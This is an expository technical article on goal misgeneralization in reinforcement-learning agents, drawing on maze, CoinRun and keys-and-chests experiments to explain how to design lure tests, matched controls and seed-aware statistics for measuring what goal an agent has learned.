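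The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal is visible in only one channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel to make. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents went for each. Every agent should have preferred the line, because in the red channel it is identical to the training goal, while the gem has the wrong shape.

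Under the formula, the gem can win only if an object loses more for being lit in the green channel than it gains for being a line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest something similar about another test of the same agents, in which some agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls. That might also explain the even split, but the researchers say they do not know the reason for it and leave the question to future research.

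### How much the training seed decides

After noticing unusual agents in several of these experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched for others by training 512 more agents. The goal was a white line on a black background. The line is visible in all three color channels, so the network has more ways to find it. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results with clustering and outlier-detection tools.

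Only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were lit in a single color channel. Two agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another became much less competent when the maze contained two white lines, even though both were exact copies of its training goal.

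A search through so many measurements will turn up some oddities by chance. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but only by a few percentage points, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss this result for that reason. But chance can't easily explain a strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes, and Agent-439 differed from the other 511 agents only in its seed.

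Image classifiers also vary between seeds. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave the infant test to 15 networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy. On one set of pictures, the networks matched objects by shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between networks. Accuracy did not predict the strength of a network's shape bias. The bias also rose and fell by up to three standard deviations within a single training run. On a second set of pictures, the average was 95.8%, so the choice of pictures mattered more than the seed.

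Other work suggests that the seed hardly affects which feature a network learns to use. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained classifiers on simple images in which color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label equally well, then tested them on images where these features disagreed. In three kinds of network, the predictions followed color far more often than any other feature, and the results varied little over 10 random initializations. Scimeca and colleagues argue that a rule based on color has a shorter description than one based on shape, and that many more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complicated ones.

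The findings of Scimeca and colleagues are compatible with those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Color may usually be easier to learn than shape, but a network can detect a yellow goal through the red channel, the green channel or both, and these may be about equally easy to learn. The seed would then strongly affect which channels the network uses but have little effect on whether it uses color. Brown and Young found that shape generally outweighs color in another maze setup, so the preference for color is not universal.

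### Designing the lures

These experiments suggest several rules for testing the agent trained on yellow stars. The first is to look at exactly what the network receives. A developer can save the shrunken image for a sample of test mazes, view the three channels separately, and count how often each lure differs from its background in at least one pixel. The developer should do the same for the training mazes, because an agent that often couldn't see its goal may have learned to find it without relying on color or shape.

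The lures also need to be about equally visible. Research on image classifiers shows that a difference in visibility can easily be mistaken for a preference. A standard test uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks often name the texture, which researchers took as evidence of a bias toward texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that texture takes up more of each picture, and that such tests "conflate salience with dependence". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured how well standard image networks recognize each cue. When the networks could give any label, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. In a new set of images that presented each cue clearly, they identified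 the shape in 46% and the texture in 63%.

Size has a similar effect during training. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colors each helped predict the label. The network relied too heavily on whichever object covered more pixels, even when that object's color was less reliable. So a developer should draw the circle and the star with the same number of pixels after shrinking. Brightness is harder to equalize, because a pure yellow object is lit in two channels and a pure red one in only one. A purple star would also be lit in two, but it would add blue, which the goal never had.

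Testing each lure alone also helps. Kim and colleagues point out that a ratio between two preferences hides how strong either one is. An agent that reaches the circle in 8% of mazes and the red star in 2% has the same ratio as one that reaches them in 80% and 20%, but the first agent rarely reaches either. Testing the red star alone also shows whether the agent can use shape at all. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that conflict tests measure which feature dominates when two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. An agent that picks the yellow circle over the red star might still go to the red star when the circle is absent.

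A pair of lures should differ in as few ways as possible, and the developer has to count the differences in the agent's inputs. Changing yellow to red switches off one channel, while changing yellow to blue changes all three. On a black background, the following tests would separate most of the possibilities:

| Objects in the maze | What the agent's choice helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Yellow star and yellow circle | Whether shape matters when color is the same |
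| Yellow star and red star | Whether the green channel matters |
| Yellow star and green star | Whether the red channel matters |
| Yellow circle and red star | Color against shape, with red shared |
| Yellow circle and green star | Color against shape, with green shared |
| Two yellow stars | Whether a second object is enough to confuse the agent |
| Blue circle alone | Whether an object unlike the goal attracts the agent |

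The blue circle shares neither a lit channel nor its shape with the yellow star. If the agent goes to it as readily as to the yellow circle, yellow may not be what attracts the agent. The agent may go to anything that stands out from the background, or it may explore in a way that quickly takes it past most of the maze. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained took about 38 steps to reach an object when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for a random agent. A developer can therefore use an invisible object as a baseline for contact without attraction.

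Finally, because one agent's preference may reflect its particular training run, the developer should repeat the procedure with many seeds and count agents separately from mazes. If 10 agents out of 10 choose the yellow circle, up to about a quarter of training runs could still produce agents that choose differently, at 95% confidence. Detecting rare cases takes far more runs. If one run in 500 produces an agent like Agent-439, a batch of 100 has only an 18% chance of including one, and the developer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance. Testing several saved versions from each run would also help, because the bias that Ritter and colleagues measured changed during training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments on this scale infeasible for frontier models.

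## Using the goal's usual position as a lure

A lure can be a place instead of an object. If a developer puts the yellow star in the top-right corner of every training maze, going to the star and going to the corner earn the same reward. The developer can then move the star and leave the corner empty. If the agent still goes to the corner, the corner is acting as a lure. A robot arm that reaches for the spot where a cup used to stand would make the same kind of mistake.

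To cover this case, x in the formula V(x) = w·φ(x) has to stand for places as well as objects. The first feature is 1 if a place contains a star, and the second is 1 if the place is the top-right corner. With w = (0.2, 0.8), a star in the corner has a value of 1.0. After the developer moves the star out of the corner, the star's value is 0.2 and the empty corner's is 0.8.

A place is harder to test than an object because the developer can remove a yellow circle from a maze to make a matched control, but can't remove the corner. One alternative is to train a second set of agents with the star in random positions and count how often they visit the corner in the same test mazes. It is also less clear what the agent responds to. It might be responding to a region of the image or to the point where two outer walls meet, or it might end up in the corner only because it keeps going up and right.

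### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the version Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Touching it ended the episode and gave a reward of 10, the only reward available. The agent trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels that varied in almost everything except the coin's position.

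The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. Shah and colleagues found the same behavior with a different training algorithm and a recurrent network, averaging over 10 training seeds. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it probably touched most coins by accident.

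To see how easily training could prevent this, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels. They counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization. With random coins in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, agents missed the coin much less often, even though ignoring it would have lost them at most 2% of the available reward in training. Larger shares helped more. The same kind of network could therefore learn to go to the coin.

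Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every training level. The resulting agent went to coins anywhere in the level. During training, an agent that only ran right could miss some coins, even though they were all near the end.

### Moving right or going to the wall

The random-coin test shows that the agent was not mainly pursuing the coin, but not what it was pursuing instead. In training, the right end of the level contained the coin, a wall and the patch of ground in front of the wall, and the agent always got there by moving right. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their first result would also fit an agent heading for a tall wall, so they ran further tests.

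Their training algorithm produces an actor, which is the policy that chooses the agent's moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. The researchers collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the researchers thought the coin might still matter somewhat.

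A developer who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent was heading for the wall. To test whether the actor was too, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. An agent whose target was the wall should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. This agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. If it had had a 3% chance of stopping each time, there would have been a 97% chance of its stopping at least once. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and the agent kept running. The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

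The table below lists four possible targets and what each predicts. The researchers ran the tests in the first two columns, and a developer could add the third:

| Possible target | Coin moved to the middle | End wall made permeable | Agent starts beyond the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes left |
| The end wall | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Goes left |
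| The coin's training place | Goes to the end | Stops before the wall or returns there | Goes left |
| Moving right | Goes to the end | Keeps going right | Keeps going right |

Moving the coin rules out only the first row, because the other three all predict that the agent will run to the end of the level. The permeable wall counts against the second and third rows, because the agent no longer has to stop at the wall.

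The permeable wall test doesn't fully rule out that the agent was heading for the wall. In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so it might have run through the wall because it had never had to learn to stop. Starting the agent beyond the wall would help test this. If it went left, "moving right" would be the wrong description. If it went right, the wall could be its target only in the sense that it approaches the wall from one side, which is hardly different from moving right.

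An agent can move right without comparing routes, because right is a direction rather than a place. A rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" might account for much of the CoinRun agent's behavior. The agent clearly misgeneralizes its goal, but its runs to the end of the level are poor evidence of internal search.

### The corner of the maze

In a harder task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in randomly generated mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that these mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. An agent that only pressed up and right would often get stuck in a dead end. The trained agent must have learned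 something more useful than that, but its visits to the corner don't show whether it compares routes.

The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. The wider the training region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

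It is surprising because, when the region is five squares wide, an agent that walks to the corner square and stops there will usually miss the cheese. To do well, it also has to respond to the cheese, at least once it gets close. Perhaps the corner is a good enough guide for most of the route and the cheese matters only for the last few steps, so training gives the agent little practice in following the cheese from far away. Such an agent would be drawn to both the corner and the cheese, and saying that it goes to the corner would describe only part of what it had learned. The five-square agent that TurnTrout's team studied did go to each of them some of the time.

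Mini and colleagues also looked at agents trained with other region sizes. Agents trained with a region one or two squares wide never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area. The study had only one agent for each size, so the exact region size at which agents begin to pursue distant cheese could depend on the training seed.

A five-square region covers 20% of the width of the largest mazes. In CoinRun, spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go to coins anywhere. In the maze, an agent trained with the cheese spread over the same fraction still sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed amount of variation to remove a location lure, and should test for one even if the goal's position varied a little in training.

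### Keys that the agent could not reach

Another game that Langosco and colleagues used contained an unplanned lure. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, and it uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

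The top right corner of the image shows the keys the agent is carrying. These keys are not in the maze, so the agent cannot reach them. Occasionally, the agent still seemed to try to collect them, and continued for the rest of the episode while chests remained unopened.

An exact searcher should ignore the displayed keys because it can't reach them, so their path distance is infinite and their discounted value is 0. But the straight-line distance to the display is finite, so the keys still attract a feature-follower.

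Suppose a follower values keys and chests at 1 each and γ is 0.9. A chest is three squares to its left, and the display is ten squares to its right. With one key in the display, the score F is 1.12 one square to the left and 1.04 one square to the right, so the follower goes to the chest. With five keys, the scores are 2.38 and 2.59, so it goes toward the display. In this example, three keys are enough to make it go toward the display. This might be why the problem appeared in the test. Keys were scarce in training and the agent could soon use them, so it probably seldom carried many at once.

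The observation slightly favors feature-following. An agent could also search for routes using a mistaken map of the maze that includes the display, and would then head for keys it wrongly treats as reachable. The agent may also have got stuck in that part of the maze for some other reason and only appeared to be after the keys. The researchers mention the behavior in passing, without saying how often it happened or comparing it with a version of the game that has no display.

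A developer could turn the accident into a test by hiding the display in some mazes and moving it to a different corner in others. If the agent followed the display, that would show that the displayed keys attract it, rather than the location. Changing the number of displayed keys without changing how many the agent carries would show whether more keys attract it more strongly. Each change should leave the rest of the image the same. For their 2025 experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game so that carried keys and keys in the maze are in separate layers of the input. This makes the two much easier for a network to tell apart, so their version is not suitable for studying this mistake.

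### How often training has to move the goal

The 2025 experiments also included a new version of the corner maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls, and the cheese's usual position was the top left corner. The input has separate layers for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the cheese can't vanish when an image shrinks. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the cheese could be anywhere, from none to all of them, and trained agents with eight seeds.

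With standard training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was randomly placed in at least about 10% of levels. They were still competent, because they did well when the cheese was in the corner and reached the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement. The two games differ in too many ways to say why the maze needed a higher percentage.

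These results also count against the explanation that the agent wants the cheese and merely expects to find it in the corner. Reaching an empty corner does not end the episode, and the input always shows where the cheese is. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, an agent that took 20 steps to the corner and then 20 more to the cheese would still earn about 0.96 of a possible 1. The agents' scores were low, so they usually did not go on to the cheese. Walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the random levels, far too few to explain the failures.

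The researchers compared standard training with methods based on regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Minimax regret training aims for the policy whose largest regret across all levels is as small as possible. The researchers proved that if training gets within ε of this ideal in a fully observable environment, the policy's return will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. This holds no matter how rarely the original training levels would have exposed the proxy goal.

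Ranking training levels by regret helps because it highlights the rare levels whose effect on the average is easy to miss. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nearly the full reward in most levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels rank highest.

The regret-based methods keep a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of levels by changing the walls or the mouse's starting position. All the methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it in a random place. ACCEL succeeded even with one such level in 100,000, the smallest nonzero share tested, but only when it used a program that solved each maze to find the best possible return. No such program is available for most real tasks.

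None of this works if the cheese is in the same place in every training level and every altered copy. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese, it prevented the problem even though the cheese was always in the corner in the original levels. The developer still has to allow the goal's position to change, and the reward has to be correct in the new levels.

The study also allows a rough comparison between a place and an object as lures. In another set of mazes, the cheese was on a dish in most training levels, and the test separated the two. Standard training needed random placement in only about 1% of levels to overcome the dish, compared with about 10% for the corner. This does not show that places are generally stronger lures, because the dish's attraction depended on how prominently the input displayed it. The researchers had repeated the dish's position in six layers of the input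 to make it easier to learn. With a single layer, the agents were fairly resistant to the dish even when levels that separated it from the cheese were very rare. When separated levels made up 0.1% of training, agents also gradually stopped going for the dish if standard training continued past its usual 200 million steps.

In the keys-and-chests game, one version of ACCEL did worse than standard training. It treated the highest return that an agent had ever achieved in a level as the best possible return. Agents rarely did well by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so this version underestimated their regret in those levels and trained on them too little.

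Some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. For each method and share of random levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent in 122 copies of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. With better methods and larger shares of random levels, agents collected the cheese from more positions. The tests covered one maze and one training seed for each setting, so they don't show how common such failures are. A developer who moved the star to only two or three places could easily miss them.

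## Measuring attraction to lures

A maze agent heading for one object will sometimes walk over another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by putting a yellow line and an invisible object in the same mazes. An agent that had learned to go to yellow lines stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, which must have been accidental because it couldn't see the object. Touching either object ended the episode, so an agent that always heads for the line would reach it only about 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore treat 80% as a full preference.

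The same baseline can correct results that fall short of a full preference. Let p be the share of mazes in which the agent heads for the lure, and b the rate of incidental contact. The agent touches the lure first if it heads for the lure and misses the other object, or if it heads for the other object and runs into the lure. The share of mazes in which it touches the lure first is therefore

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b.

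If that share is 65% and b is 20%, then p = (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 75%. If the observed share is 50%, p is also 50%.

This correction assumes that the agent always heads for one of the two objects, and that each is equally likely to be in the way of the other. It is also sensitive to b: p would be 71% if the true rate of incidental contact were 15%, and 80% if it were 25%. The correction also widens the margin of sampling error, from about 3 percentage points to 5 for an observed 65% in 1,000 mazes.

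The 20% comes from one agent in five-by-five mazes, and a developer can't apply it to other mazes. For example, Langosco and colleagues measured 89% for the yellow gem in mazes up to 25 squares wide, and using the 20% there would turn the 89% into an impossible 115%. An agent in a large maze probably runs into fewer objects by accident, so the developer has to measure incidental contact in the mazes used for the test.

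### Matched controls

Incidental contact is much more common in CoinRun, where the agent runs through the whole level and often hits the coin on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a baseline, a developer might conclude that the agent usually goes for the coin.

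For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that cycles randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. This agent can't respond to the coin, yet it got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's rate was 3.63 percentage points higher, a difference that sampling error can't explain with so many levels. But the trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and the researchers thought this skill could plausibly account for the difference.

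A small advantage in survival would be enough to produce the observed gap. If both agents are equally likely to hit a coin as they pass it, and the comparison agent gets as far as the coin in 80% of levels, the trained agent would only have to do so in 85%. The researchers then looked at the trained agent's behavior and saw it run past coins. In one level, it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

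A better control has the same skills as the agent but ignores the lure. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that treated the coin as invisible would still hit it. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level hit it more often than this baseline. The coin may therefore have attracted them a little, although they mostly ran to the end.

The upper end of the scale also needs a reference. Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent, ACE, to seek the coin. Their software used unlabeled images from the test levels to produce two candidate rewards, and a person picked the right one. ACE got the coin in only 71.70% of levels, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling. ACE beat the comparison agent by 16.20 percentage points and the ordinary trained agent beat it by 3.63, which puts the ordinary agent 22% of the way from the comparison agent to ACE. This doesn't measure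 its attraction to the coin, because the three agents also differ in skill.

A matched control keeps the agent, maze and starting position the same and changes only the lure. Making the lure invisible is often the simplest choice, because the episode can still end when the agent touches it. If the developer removes the lure instead, the software has to record whether the agent crosses the square where the lure was before it reaches anything else. Replacing a yellow circle with a blue one tests whether any visible object would attract the agent as much.

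If the agent touches the yellow circle in 65% of mazes when it is visible and in 20% when it is invisible, seeing the circle raises the rate by 45 percentage points. The developer should compare the two versions maze by maze. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that, in language-model tests, pairing results this way usually makes a comparison more precise, because each item's difficulty affects both sides and cancels out.

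### Forced passes, time-outs and competence

In a maze without loops, one object can block the only path to the other, so the agent touches the blocking object first whichever one it prefers. The 89% figure for the yellow gem excludes mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, but Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line.

Leaving out only one kind of forced pass can make an agent appear to have a preference when it has none. Suppose the line blocks the gem in 10% of mazes, the gem blocks the line in another 10%, and the agent has no preference. If the developer drops only the first group, the agent reaches the gem first in 56% of the remaining mazes. To find both groups, the developer can treat one object's square as a wall and check whether any route to the other object remains, then repeat the check with the objects swapped.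 Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided the problem by using mazes without dead ends.

An agent may also reach neither object before the time limit. Suppose it reaches the yellow circle in 60 mazes and the red star in 20, and runs out of time in another 20. It reaches the circle in 60% of all mazes, but in 75% of the mazes where it reaches either object. The first figure depends on competence as well as preference, and the second leaves out the failures, so the developer should report all three counts.

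An agent can lose competence without timing out. Ramanauskas and Şimşek allowed 500 steps per episode, and a random agent took only 96 on average, so it usually reached an object in time. A random agent would reach each of two similar objects about equally often, so it could easily be mistaken for a competent agent with no preference. To tell the two apart, they plotted each agent's preference against its mean episode length.

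They note that the mean number of steps can be misleading. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and gets stuck for all 500 steps in the rest has a mean of about 200 and a median of 4. They rarely saw this, but it is easy to check for, such as by counting the mazes in which the agent takes at most twice as many steps as the shortest route.

A lure test should measure competence in the test levels as well as the training levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and they counted missed coins in the test levels. This separates failures of competence from failures to pursue the coin, but it can't detect an agent that loses its competence only in the test levels.

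A recurrent agent can outperform a memoryless one mostly because it can track time, rather than because it remembers its surroundings. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to pick up a red ball in a small grid world that also contained a green key as a distractor. The reward shrank with time, and episodes ended after 32 steps. Agents with a recurrent network succeeded 25 percentage points more often than agents without memory, but when a memoryless network of the same size received the step number as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the recurrent one. A developer comparing lure rates in recurrent and feedforward agents should therefore give both the step number.

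### Many episodes or many training runs

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 episodes, or about 91 times. The usual 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from 83% to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated many small tests and found that such intervals are too narrow. With 100 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

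They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For an observed proportion q in n episodes, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With q = 91/102, this gives the range quoted earlier, 82% to 94%. The Wilson interval and the usual interval differ little here, but they differ much more near 0% or 100%. If an agent reaches the yellow circle in 20 mazes out of 20, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty is left, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

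Either interval describes how one trained agent behaves in mazes of this kind. The developer usually wants to know what the training method tends to produce, and for that the agent is a sample of one. Reveron-Fonseca separates the sources of error with a formula from educational testing. For R training runs, each tested E times in the same M mazes, the variance of the average is

σ²(run)/R + σ²(run × maze)/(RM) + σ²(noise)/(RME).

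The first term reflects overall differences between runs. The second reflects mazes that are easier for some agents than for others, and the third reflects chance differences when the same agent repeats the same maze. More mazes and repetitions shrink the second and third terms, but only more runs shrink the first.

Suppose agents go to the lure in 65% of mazes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. If the developer tests one agent in 10,000 mazes, the standard error of the average is still 20 points. Testing 20 agents in 100 mazes each takes a fifth as many episodes and reduces the standard error to 4.6 points.

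Treating episodes as independent would hide this problem. The standard remedy is to treat each agent's episodes as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the results within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation. With the figures above, 1,000 episodes from one agent give about as much information as 6 episodes from 6 different agents. When there are few clusters, even intervals adjusted for clustering can be too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

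Reveron-Fonseca estimated these terms for 30 pairs of training runs. A developer would need 43 pairs to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in success between the recurrent and memoryless agents, and 11 pairs to detect a difference of 10 points. Testing every agent three times would reduce the 43 pairs only to 36, because most of the variation was between runs. Measuring preferences between lures may require more pairs, because with some training methods the feature an agent pursues depends almost entirely on the seed.

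The same data show why a developer should not reduce each agent to a label such as "prefers color". Reveron-Fonseca also counted a run as having learned the task if its success rate passed a threshold in two consecutive checks. When the saved agents repeated the same mazes, this classification changed for 8 of the 30 recurrent agents. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of successful runs would take 93 pairs.

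Using more mazes helps if the conclusion is meant to cover mazes outside the test set. With 64 test mazes, Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 pairs of runs to estimate the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 points on those mazes, and 178 pairs to estimate it as precisely for new mazes.

No fixed number of runs is always enough. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few if a few runs differ greatly from the rest. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds in eight environments. The margin of error fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. In two environments, the margin was smaller with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. A small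 margin of error from three runs is therefore poor evidence that the seed doesn't matter.

An average can also be far from how any individual agent behaves. If half of 100 agents go to the yellow circle in 90% of mazes and the other half in 10%, the average is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. Every agent is far outside that interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals, which describe the spread of individual agents, to anyone interested in more than the average. For a lure test, a plot with one dot per agent would show the two groups.

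### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

Testing one pair of objects can't show whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. In 2026, Brown and Young tested agents on every pair from a set of 24 objects. They trained the agents in eight-by-eight mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The training goals were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue, 12 objects in all. For the tests, they added the color green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond.

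The 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 episodes, for 27,600 episodes per agent. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red and black objects. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108. They left blue objects out of the second stage because red and blue each use a single image channel, so blue should behave like red.

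To summarize an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the predicted chance that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400)).

Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor, with a score of 0. The agent in the example reached the yellow circle in 60 mazes, reached the red star in 20 and ran out of time in 20. The first outcome was three times as common as each of the others, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so the circle scores 191 and the star scores 0. If an object has a negative score, it attracts the agent so weakly that the agent is more likely to run out of time than to reach it when it is the only object in the maze.

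Scores like these can only describe an agent whose choices are consistent. If it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must also usually choose A over C. The 89.73% accuracy on held-out pairs, mentioned earlier, comes from a test of this consistency. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the rest, and averaged the accuracy over nearly 300 agents, including those described below that trained with distractors. They excluded pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. But an agent with no preference would still show a gap of at least 10 points by chance in about a third of tests, so some of the remaining errors may be noise.

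The researchers counted whichever object the agent touched first as its choice, so the choices include accidental contact. This pulls the two shares closer together, but it should rarely change which is larger if both objects are equally likely to be in the agent's path.

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature. Shape usually mattered more than color, and the cross mattered most. Black, the color of the walls, mattered least. But the result depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. A developer who tested only one of these agents would conclude that this kind of network generalizes by shape or by color, depending on which agent they tested.

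Earlier goals still affected agents' behavior after further training. An agent that had learned to go to blue diamonds and then red crosses was still strongly attracted to blue things and to diamonds. The researchers compared agents whose training differed only in the relevant feature and found that this pattern held generally across the two-stage agents. A developer who knows only the latest goal may therefore not think to test the lures that attract the agent most.

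When two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal made agents more attracted to the shared feature and limited how much they came to value the new one. For example, agents trained on red crosses after learning to go to a red object of another shape valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Reversing the order of such goals could substantially change what the agent preferred, but order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

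### Predicting attraction from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

In the formula V(x) = w·φ(x), it splits the weights into two parts, w = Sz. The list z holds the ten numbers, which start out equal and change during training. The table S, called the saliency matrix, is the same for all agents. It describes how strongly the network tends to learn each feature, and how training on one feature affects others. Reaching nothing has a value of 0, so if the goal g is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

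p = e^V(g) / (1 + e^V(g)).

Training raises p, but real agents do not reach their goal every time. The method therefore maximizes

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The function h is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half. A larger τ therefore represents a less reliable agent.

We can now derive the value of an object the agent never trained on. Training changes z in the direction that increases J fastest, which follows from three derivatives:

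- dJ/dp = 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p) = 1 − τV(g), because (1 − p)/p = e^(−V(g))
- dp/dV(g) = p(1 − p)
- dV(g)/dz = Sᵀφ(g), where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped

Their product is (1 − τV(g)) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ(g). It becomes zero when V(g) = 1/τ, so that is the value at which training stops. Until then, every change to z is in the direction Sᵀφ(g). If z starts at zero, it must end up as some multiple of Sᵀφ(g), and the multiple that makes V(g) equal to 1/τ is 1/(τ‖Sᵀφ(g)‖²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For any other object x, this gives

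V(x) = (1/τ) · φ(x)·SSᵀφ(g) / ‖Sᵀφ(g)‖².

Suppose an agent was trained on yellow stars, every color has a saliency of 1 and every shape a saliency of 2, and features do not affect each other. Let τ be 0.2, so the yellow star has a value of 5. The denominator is 1² + 2² = 5. The yellow circle shares only the color, so its value is 5 × 1/5 = 1. The red star shares only the shape, so its value is 5 × 4/5 = 4. Shape has twice the saliency of color but contributes four times the value, because saliency affects both how fast z changes and how much z counts.

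With both lures in the maze, the agent chooses the red star with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + 1), or about 94%. It chooses the yellow circle about 5% of the time and reaches neither about 2% of the time. But a lure that the agent rarely chooses over another can still attract it when it is the only object in the maze. If the circle is alone, the formula predicts that the agent will go to it 73% of the time.

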